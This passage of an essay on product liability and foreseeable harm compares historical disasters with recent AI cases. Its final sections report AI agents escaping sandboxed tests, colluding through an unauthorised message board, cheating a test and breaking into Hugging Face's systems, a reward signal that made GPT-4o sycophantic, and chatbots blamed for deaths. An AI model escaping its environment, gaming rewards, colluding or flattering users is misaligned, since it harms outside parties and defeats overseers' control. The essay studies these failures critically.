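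A country could therefore exclude the defence for some kinds of AI system, and Izquierdo Grau expected a rule of this sort to produce unequal treatment across Europe. The country could not cap developers' liability in return, as Germany does for medicines, because the directive forbids national limits on the amount of damages. Germany can keep its caps only because the directive does not affect special liability systems that existed in July 1985.

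### National laws and the dispute over AI liability

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By June only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published draft bills, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The German cabinet adopted its bill in December 2025, and Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* gives the deadline as its planned start date. Within the United Kingdom, only Northern Ireland must apply the directive.

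The Law Commission proposed its own reforms for Great Britain on 8 October 2026. Its *Product liability* explains that they would extend strict liability to software, AI systems and the design features of social media platforms. The Commission recommended against a development-risk defence almost fifty years ago, but now proposes to keep it. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) reports that the revised wording would clarify that courts should judge the defence by objective, accessible knowledge, as the EU does.

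Other parts of the proposal would help claimants more. When evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, a company could either accept the alleged defect and pay a reduced share of the damages, starting at 50 per cent, or contest the claim and have to disprove the defect. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* also lists seven principles, any of which would be enough to show a defect. Under the first, a product is defective if expected use causes harm beyond what people ordinarily associate with that use. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

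In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament debated in October 2026 whether to bring it back. The Socialists and the Greens want new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful AI model to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" instead of innovation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full set of rules.

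The phone charger example supports the product liability directive, which already covers AI systems, more than it supports a further law. A new law would matter mostly for harms the directive leaves out, such as discrimination and purely financial loss. Kokalari's reply is incomplete, because the AI Act regulates companies but does not give injured people a right to damages. Some countries are making their own rules instead of waiting for an EU law. Italy, for example, introduced a rebuttable presumption of causation for people harmed by AI systems in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

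### A chatbot that gives dangerous advice

Suppose a man who takes a heart drug asks a chatbot for a natural way to sleep better. It recommends a herbal extract that reacts badly with his drug, and he collapses. Pharmacology references describe the reaction, but nobody at the developer expected the chatbot to give this advice, and no tester had seen it do so.

The developer might first argue that advice is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. The man can answer that the chatbot is software and that what it did when it ran hurt him. His argument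 seems stronger because the directive expressly covers AI systems, but no court has decided the question under the new rules.

If the chatbot is a defective product, the development-risk defence depends on how the court describes the defect. Developers and researchers know very well that chatbots sometimes give confident, harmful medical advice, although nobody knew that this model would recommend this extract to someone taking this drug. Under Burton's rule, that general knowledge probably defeats the defence. Each answer is like a bag of blood from a supply in which some bags are known to be infected, and the developer cannot excuse itself by showing that it could not identify which answer was dangerous.

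The comparison is imperfect because an infected bag differs from a clean one, whereas every copy of the model has the same tendency. The developer could also object that if "chatbots sometimes give bad advice" is a sufficient description of the defect, no AI developer could use the defence, even though the directive left it available to them. Drug companies know that new drugs can have unexpected side effects, yet nobody thinks this general knowledge makes every side effect discoverable. The objection has some force, but bad advice about drug interactions is a much narrower category than bad advice in general, and a careful developer would think of testing for it.

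The 1997 ruling creates another problem for the developer, because anyone could have discovered the fault by typing the man's question. The developer can reply that the number of possible questions has no practical limit, and that a defect is not discoverable just because someone might find it by chance. That reply would be more convincing from a company that had tested thousands of drug combinations than from one that had tested none. Even so, the test in Article 11 is whether the state of knowledge allowed anyone to discover the defect, regardless of the cost of looking.

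An American court that followed *Beshada* would treat the developer as if it had known about the danger. Under *Feldman*, the developer could try to prove that the information was not reasonably available, but it would struggle because the drug interaction was in reference books and the model was on the developer's own computers.

The defence is more likely to succeed if the kind of harm is new, not just the chatbot's particular answer. Suppose months of conversation with a chatbot caused a psychological illness that no researcher had described or had any reason to look for. The developer might escape liability to the first people who fell ill. Once a doctor published credible case reports, the developer could no longer rely on the defence for later injuries from a model it still controlled.

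## What the cases have in common: blame for ignoring warnings

Courts, inquiries and the public usually excused a maker for not knowing about a danger at the start, but seldom excused what it did after the first warning. This pattern warrants caution because everyone who judged the makers already knew what had happened. All eight products also did serious harm, so they cannot show how often a maker is right to ignore a warning.

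### The eight cases compared

The table shows the time from the first early warning to effective action, meaning the first step by anyone that stopped or sharply reduced the harm. Thalidomide and social media have two rows each because evidence of their different harms emerged at different times.

| Case | Launch | First warning | Effective action | Gap | Who judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
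| Comet | 1952 | September 1953: test cabin cracked | April 1954: grounded | 7 months | Public inquiry | Nobody to blame |
| CFCs | 1930 | 1974: ozone theory published | 1988: DuPont announced phase-out | 14 years | No court or inquiry | Little blame, and a medal for DuPont |
| Thalidomide: nerve damage | 1957 | 1958: first reports | 1961: withdrawn | 3 years | Aachen court | No verdict, but judges found the warnings late |
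| Thalidomide: malformations | 1957 | November 1961 (1959 if the Australian affidavits are right) | November 1961: withdrawn | 12 days (or 2 years) | Aachen court | No verdict on foreseeability |
| Asbestos insulation (US) | 19th century | 1930: British factory study | Early 1970s: workplace limits | About 40 years | Juries and appeal courts | Liable; many bankruptcies |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1923 | 1922: scientists' warnings | 1976–80: lead in petrol halved | Over 50 years | Court reviewing the lead limits | Limits upheld; almost no damages |
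| Therac-25 | 1982 | June 1985: first overdose | February 1987: routine use stopped | 20 months | US regulator | Declared defective; lawsuits settled |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2017 | 2012: simulator test | March 2019: grounded | 6 years | Congressional committee, prosecutors | Boeing admitted deceiving regulators and paid; charge later dismissed |
| Facebook's ranking formula | 2018 | 2017: employee's memo | September 2020: angry reactions stopped counting | 3 years | No court | No ruling on the formula |
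| Instagram and teenagers | 2010 | 2019: internal survey | 2026: settlement terms, effect unknown | 7 years | Los Angeles jury | Negligent; under appeal |

Some of these dates are debatable. The European Environment Agency dates the asbestos case from 1898 to 1998, when Britain decided on a ban, which is a gap of a century. If de Havilland could have learned very little from the cracked test cabin, the count would start from the Elba crash and the gap would be three months.

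On any reasonable choice of dates, the makers received little blame for their early ignorance. Lord Cohen excused the Comet's designers, the Aachen judges excused Grünenthal's testing before the launch, and almost nobody blames the makers of CFCs for what they did before 1974. But the Aachen judges criticised Grünenthal for being slow to warn about nerve damage, and AECL's critics object most strongly to the assurances it gave after patients had been burned. The makers of leaded petrol and the 737 MAX could not plead early ignorance, because the first warnings came before their products were launched.

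There is good reason to judge a maker differently before and after a warning. Before any warning, it has to search for dangers without knowing where to look, and no search can cover everything. A warning identifies a specific danger to check. Finding out whether a sleeping pill damages nerves takes far less work than testing for every possible injury, so a maker that doesn't do it has less excuse.

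Leaded petrol is the clearest exception, though more for liability than for blame. The warnings were early, specific and public, but the makers paid almost nothing because nobody could trace a loss of IQ to one company's additive. Historians have still judged the companies harshly. DuPont's treatment over CFCs is a milder exception.

The Comet is an exception to this pattern of blame, because Cohen also excused the decision to resume flights after an unexplained break-up near Elba. He may have been lenient because the advisers could tell from that crash that something was wrong, but not what.

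### What else affected the judgments

Several other factors seem to have influenced the outcomes, though eight cases are too few to separate their effects. Identifiable victims mattered most for liability. Clarence Borel could name the products he had worked with, while a skin cancer patient cannot show that CFCs caused the disease.

Internal documents mattered more for blame than for liability. The appeal court upheld the Borel verdict four years before lawyers obtained Sumner Simpson's letters, so liability did not depend on them. But the letters changed the accusation from failing to read the medical journals to hiding what the journals contained. Boeing's emails had a similar effect.

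Makers also made themselves easier to blame by giving assurances they had no evidence for. Distillers told doctors that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and AECL told hospitals that a new switch had made the Therac-25 100,000 times safer. A company that has claimed to know how safe its product is can hardly plead ignorance later. Withholding information also counted against makers, as with MCAS and asbestos insulation.

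The time between exposure and injury affected both how quickly the authorities acted and how easily those responsible could escape blame. When aircraft crashed or patients were burned, the authorities acted within two years of the first accident, but slow harms took decades to stop. A long delay gives the maker a better excuse at first, because early users stay healthy. It also protects the people responsible, who may be dead before anyone can prove the harm.

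### The European Environment Agency's two studies

The European Environment Agency has made the best-known attempt to learn from cases like these. For the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), it chose 14 hazards, including asbestos and CFCs, whose effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. It asked each author when the first credible warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what losses their action or inaction caused, and what future decision-makers could learn.

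Many of the authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who helped discover the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs and similar chemicals. The agency disclosed this and said it expected the authors to be objective. Their involvement gave them detailed knowledge, but a scientist whose warning proved right is not the ideal person to judge those who doubted it.

The volume drew twelve lessons, including that governments should pay for long-term monitoring, look for gaps in scientific knowledge and compare a product with its alternatives. Another was that they should act when there are reasonable grounds for concern, to avoid "paralysis by analysis".

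The agency's model of such action is John Snow, a London physician. In September 1854 he found that nearly all of 83 people who had just died of cholera near Golden Square had drunk from the Broad Street pump. The authorities removed its handle the day after he recommended doing so, although most experts rejected his theory that dirty water spread the disease. Robert Koch announced the discovery of the cholera bacterium 30 years later. If Snow had been wrong, some residents would have walked further for water. His example is therefore a good argument for precautions that cause little inconvenience, but it is little help in judging more burdensome ones.

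A second volume, in 2013, added leaded petrol, mercury, tobacco smoke and the pesticide DDT, as well as newer concerns such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. The editors chose the topics with advice from scientists, including members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health, and independent experts reviewed the chapters. The European Environment Agency concluded from nine health cases that there had been "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action", that businesses had been slow and sometimes obstructive, and that independent research was valuable. It attributed most of the historical harms to "irresponsible corporations".

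That conclusion fits the asbestos and leaded petrol cases well, but it has a serious weakness as a general rule about warnings. The historical cases in both volumes, like the eight in the table, were chosen after the harm was known, and then searched for earlier warnings. If companies received 1,000 credible warnings and 50 proved right, a historian who studied the 50 disasters would find an ignored warning every time and might conclude that companies should always act on warnings. But withdrawing a product after every warning would have been a mistake 950 times. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

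The agency saw the problem in 2001 and asked industry representatives for cases in which regulators took precautions that proved unnecessary. Some people recommended *Facts versus fears*, an American publication that described about 25 supposed false alarms. The agency invited them to submit the strongest half-dozen, but they declined after the examples did not stand up to closer examination. The first volume therefore contained no false alarms.

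### How often warnings are wrong

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner later searched more systematically for genuine regulatory false alarms in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner retold the study in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's 2013 volume. They explain that a case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 to 95 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

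They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that someone had called false alarms. They then compared each claim with reviews by international bodies or national agencies, or with scientific journals if there were no such reviews.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
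| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critic had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine false alarms were the American swine flu campaign of 1976, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with the dangers regulators miss.

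In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but argued that the criteria were biased against finding any. In his view, the researchers called some risks real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and ambiguous statistical links as proven causes. This would make false alarms look rare even if they were common.

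Hansen and Tickner accept that such classifications are partly subjective, and they published the full list so that others could check it. But Hansen was also one of the 2013 volume's editors, according to the European Environment Agency, so the volume was not a neutral place to settle the dispute.

The definition also leaves out many warnings that matter to a manufacturer. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a regulatory false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That is reasonable in a study of regulators, but it was still a false alarm for a vaccine maker deciding whether to believe the warning.

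The figure of 4 in 88 is also not an error rate for warnings in general, because the 88 were cases that critics had picked out as mistakes, and the study did not count all the warnings that regulators or companies received. The study is good evidence that the critics' lists were poor, since nearly a third of their supposed false alarms were real dangers.

The four false alarms show how much the harm from being wrong depends on the response. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, in a way that apparently doesn't apply to people, and the resulting scare led to warning labels. The swine flu scare led the US government to vaccinate about 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million of the unvaccinated.

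A maker that receives a warning can usually start with modest steps, such as investigating, keeping records and telling its users, rather than something as drastic as a mass vaccination. The strongest complaints against the makers in the table concern cheap steps of this kind, such as a notice about nerve damage, a sensor on a turntable or a paragraph in a pilots' manual. These steps would have been sensible even if most such warnings were false. The evidence is much weaker for expensive steps, such as giving up CFCs in refrigerators in 1974.

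### Hindsight bias

The other reason for caution is that a danger looks more obvious after it has done harm. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in a 1975 paper, reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true. Everyone then estimated from the facts in the account how likely each of the four endings had been.

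Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events. In all 24, people who had read the reported ending thought it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. They could not ignore what they knew, and apparently did not notice its effect.

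Fischhoff's groups were small, usually about 20 people. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the work and one success, a 2021 study with 890 participants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but other researchers have found the same bias in surgeons, physicians and nurses.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested it on a question of negligence. They used a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

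B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. In the experiment, a city had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to employ an operator through the winter, in case ice or debris got stuck under the bridge and caused a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the city should hire the operator only if the chance of a flood in any year was above 10 per cent.

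The participants were 76 Stanford students, who spent about half an hour watching slides and listening to recorded testimony. One group acted as city planners before any flood. The other two groups acted as jurors after a flood and heard almost the same evidence. A judge told one of the juror groups to beware of hindsight and imagine how events might have turned out differently.

| Group | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
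|---|---|
| Planners, before any flood | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Jurors, after a flood | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| Jurors warned about hindsight | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

If real jurors behaved the same way, about a third of them would condemn a decision they would have approved beforehand, and the judge's warning would hardly help. Unlike real jurors, however, the students decided alone, and nobody told those acting as jurors that the claimant had to prove the case. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that leaving out this instruction may have exaggerated the difference.

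An outcome can be legitimate evidence of how large a risk was beforehand. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for not systematically considering outcomes in this way. The two Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, for example, were strong reasons to reject AECL's estimate that the computer would almost never select the wrong mode. But they were not evidence of what AECL could have known in 1983.

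### Why dated records are better evidence

An expert testifying in the 1970s about what a careful manufacturer would have expected in the 1930s has much the same task as the people in Fischhoff's second experiment, who mostly failed. A document written at the time is better evidence because its author did not know the outcome. Boeing's test pilot called his simulator result "catastrophic" almost six years before the first crash. Heinrich Mückter noted the growing number of side-effect reports in April 1960. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is also useful because she acted on her suspicion before anyone had connected the drug with birth defects.

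Records don't remove the bias completely. In the drawbridge experiment, planners and jurors received the same memo, in which city officials warned of flooding and recommended considering an operator. The jurors still judged the city more harshly. Fischhoff also found that people who knew the outcome changed their minds about which facts had been important. He quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the warnings before Pearl Harbor that afterwards "a signal is always crystal clear".

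Lawyers who search a large company's emails after a disaster will probably find a warning about almost anything. The email proves that the company received the warning, but not that it stood out from the others. A court also needs to know how many similar warnings the company received, how often they were right and how it replied. The crack in the Comet's test cabin, for example, looks like a clearer warning now than it did in 1953. Facebook's managers had less excuse, because by 2019 the company's own measurements had confirmed what one employee had suggested two years earlier.

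A second bias, outcome bias, can affect even a judge who reads the records correctly. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes it as the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents must have been careless. A dated memo can show what the maker knew, but it does not correct this assumption.

Hindsight bias is therefore a serious objection to blaming a maker for not foreseeing a risk nobody had suggested to it, especially a small one, but a weak objection when the maker had a written warning and could have acted cheaply, as Boeing could. Hindsight bias also can't explain the lenient decisions. Cohen and the Aachen judges knew what harm the Comet and thalidomide had done, and they still excused the makers' early ignorance. Since the bias should have made them harsher, those parts of their decisions are more convincing.

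Relying on internal records gives companies a reason not to study the harm their products do or keep records of it, because future claimants may use those records as evidence. Courts can weaken this incentive by applying constructive knowledge strictly, treating a company as if it knew what a careful maker's records would have shown.

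## What AI developers have said they did not foresee

AI developers have already had to explain harms they say they neither intended nor expected. The best-known examples are a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, deaths that families blame on chatbots, and tests in which AI agents entered other companies' computer systems. Outsiders can judge these events less confidently than the older cases because most of the evidence comes from the developers or from lawsuits that settled or are still undecided.

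### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then talked to. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Besides praising users, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The main source for what went wrong is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published eight days later.

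OpenAI refines a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several "reward signals", and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably favoured flattery, much as Facebook's formula favoured posts that drew comments. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

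OpenAI's standard tests covered maths, coding and other skills, as well as general usefulness and personality. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of these tests tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Other researchers there were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

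Some expert testers said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and decided to release the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. Most makers in the older cases took far longer to act, but restoring an old version of a program is much easier than recalling a drug.

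This looks like a missed warning, though a mild one. OpenAI knew about sycophancy and could have tested for it, since it promised to add such tests as soon as the update failed. Its failure to act on the testers' remarks is easier to excuse, because a complaint about tone does not identify a particular danger. OpenAI also said it had not focused on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice because they were less common a year earlier. That explains the gap in its tests but does not excuse it, since nobody was better placed to see how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these details, but they are its own account of what happened.

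### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to AI characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the app. She alleged that the company had designed it to manipulate users. Futurism reports that she also accused the company of recklessly releasing it to teenagers despite known dangers.

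On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the plaintiff's claims. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", although she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The Los Angeles social media verdict later relied on a similar distinction.

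Garcia's lawyers said in Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the central issue was whether the app was a defective product that caused "foreseeable harms to young people". Conway did not decide that issue, because a judge considering a request to dismiss a case this early assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give claimants "false hope".

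The parties settled in January 2026 on confidential terms. As with the Therac-25, the settlement ended the best chance of finding out what the company knew. There is too little public evidence to tell whether Character Technologies ignored a warning.

### The cases against OpenAI in San Francisco

OpenAI faces many more claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide that April, accused the company of failing to stop his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's systems had documented the themes of those conversations in detail and that the company could have sent the conversations to a human reviewer. They also allege that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

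Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune (2025)). If documents confirm this, OpenAI would be in much the same position as Boeing, whose test pilot had recorded the danger before the 737 MAX entered service.

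MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and recommended San Francisco as the venue. Coordination puts similar cases under one judge to save time and does not indicate who is right. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

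Others have since sued. Paul Hebert, who runs a group for people dependent on chatbots, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. At the start of December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). In April, a judge let the claim continue in a related federal case about a man who killed his mother and himself. He rejected only the procedural objection that the family had also sued in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

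One of the newest cases resembles the imaginary one in which a chatbot recommended a dangerous herbal extract. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medicine and urged her to keep it from her doctors. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's rules treated copyright as a firm limit but let users override the guidance on medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

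That comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have set a stricter limit, but not that it should have refused all medical questions. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and many of them presumably get useful answers. A narrower rule against helping people stop prescribed medicines would have blocked far fewer of those answers. OpenAI has not yet answered the claim in court. Its spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued.

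The date of each injury matters a great deal for these claims. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that sycophantic behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. From then on it could hardly argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable, yet it kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another nine months, removing it the day after Wan died. OpenAI can still dispute that the chatbot caused any particular death, or argue that it had made the model safer by then. For earlier deaths such as Adam Raine's, foreseeability depends on whether the alleged internal warnings existed and what they described.

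### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the attack, is due to stand trial in June 2027 (Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). In May 2026 the widow of one victim sued OpenAI, alleging that Ikner had used ChatGPT to plan the attack and that the company "knew this would happen" (Martin (2026), in *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*). A survivor who sued in August alleges that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week (Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

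OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal misuses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find online and had not encouraged violence, according to PBS. In late November, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the claims (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

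The strength of OpenAI's main argument depends on what the company is accused of failing to do. Someone at OpenAI could have warned the police only if they knew about this man and this plan. Perhaps nobody there read his messages, and questions about when a building is busy are usually innocent. But the widow also argues that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert people when a conversation suggested danger. The company needed to foresee only that some users would seek help with violence for that claim to hold, and any careful developer would expect that.

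It is harder to say whether a company knows what its users have typed into its computers. Courts could apply constructive knowledge and treat OpenAI as aware of anything a reasonable monitoring system would have flagged. That would encourage developers to look for danger, but also to read many private conversations. If a filter checked 300 million users a week and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, reviewers would have to read 30,000 false alarms a week and decide whether to report each one to the police.

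The families of people shot at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 make a stronger allegation about what OpenAI knew. They say it had already flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public (2026)). OpenAI told the court in November that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to report a patient's credible threats (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). That argument is about duty, so it could succeed even if the company had clear warning. If the allegation is true, Tumbler Ridge is a case of a missed warning, whatever the court decides. The Florida case could turn out to be either a missed warning or an unforeseen harm, because the evidence so far does not show what OpenAI's systems detected.

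Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, accusing them of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and of marketing it as safe, even for children (NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). As with thalidomide, the claim concerns what the company told the public about a risk it had reason to suspect, so it doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew about one gunman.

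### AI agents that entered other companies' systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by running programs and using other software. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work separately on isolated virtual computers without internet access. Instead, they communicated through an unauthorised message board, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also entered parts of OpenAI's own network.

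Nobody had told the agents to do this. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the agents were trying to pass the test, and one investigator said that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed that the marking system also checked how they had found them.

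OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July problems |
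| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents put an internal service out of action | Rebuilt the service, removed exposed passwords and restarted the tests |
| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity | Investigated, began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

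The agents broke into Hugging Face between the third and fourth of these dates. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

This is the clearest missed warning among the events in which a developer has described its own conduct. By 27 June OpenAI's staff knew that agents were doing things the test was supposed to prevent. Stopping an internal test would have delayed some research, but customers would have lost nothing, so under the second Wagon Mound case even a modest risk to outsiders justified a pause. OpenAI's response on 5 July resembles AECL's treatment of the Therac-25. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and continued, and within days the agents found new ones.

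OpenAI's best excuse is that different people held different parts of the information. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board, so they treated it as an ordinary security fault. This explains the mistake, but a company should ensure that reports of agents escaping their limits reach whoever decides whether to continue. OpenAI accepts, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

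OpenAI also found evidence in its training records when it reviewed them after the attack. During one training run, agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The review used monitoring that OpenAI had improved with the attack in mind, so the tools it was using in June might have missed the pattern. But the general danger was familiar, and OpenAI's account mentions decade-old research on AI systems that earned rewards in unintended ways. Cooperation between agents that were supposed to work alone was more plausibly a surprise, at least until the team saw signs of it in May.

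The independent evidence does not cover the most important weeks. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune (2026)). Their 91-page analysis could therefore cover how the agents cooperated during the attack, but not why staff let the test continue in June. The public has to rely on OpenAI for that explanation, though the company does describe its own failures in some detail, as de Havilland did when it helped the Comet investigators.

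Other developers have reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the first time in April. Meta also said that one of its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios. There is too little public evidence to tell whether Anthropic took three months to notice the first incident, which would suggest poor monitoring, or noticed earlier and did not make it public, which would suggest a failure to warn. Since OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, no developer that runs such tests can call this kind of harm unforeseeable.

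Official inquiries into the Hugging Face attack began within weeks. In late August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed evidence from OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. These steps are not findings of fault, but they could supply information that METR and Redwood had to leave out, especially if the records show how many harmless alerts the on-call staff had dealt with before 27 June.

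## Where the precedents fit trained AI systems and where they fail

Unlike AECL and Boeing, the developer of a language model cannot look for faults by reading the code or the design. This makes some lessons from the older cases harder to apply to AI, though most still hold.

### Why a trained model has no specification

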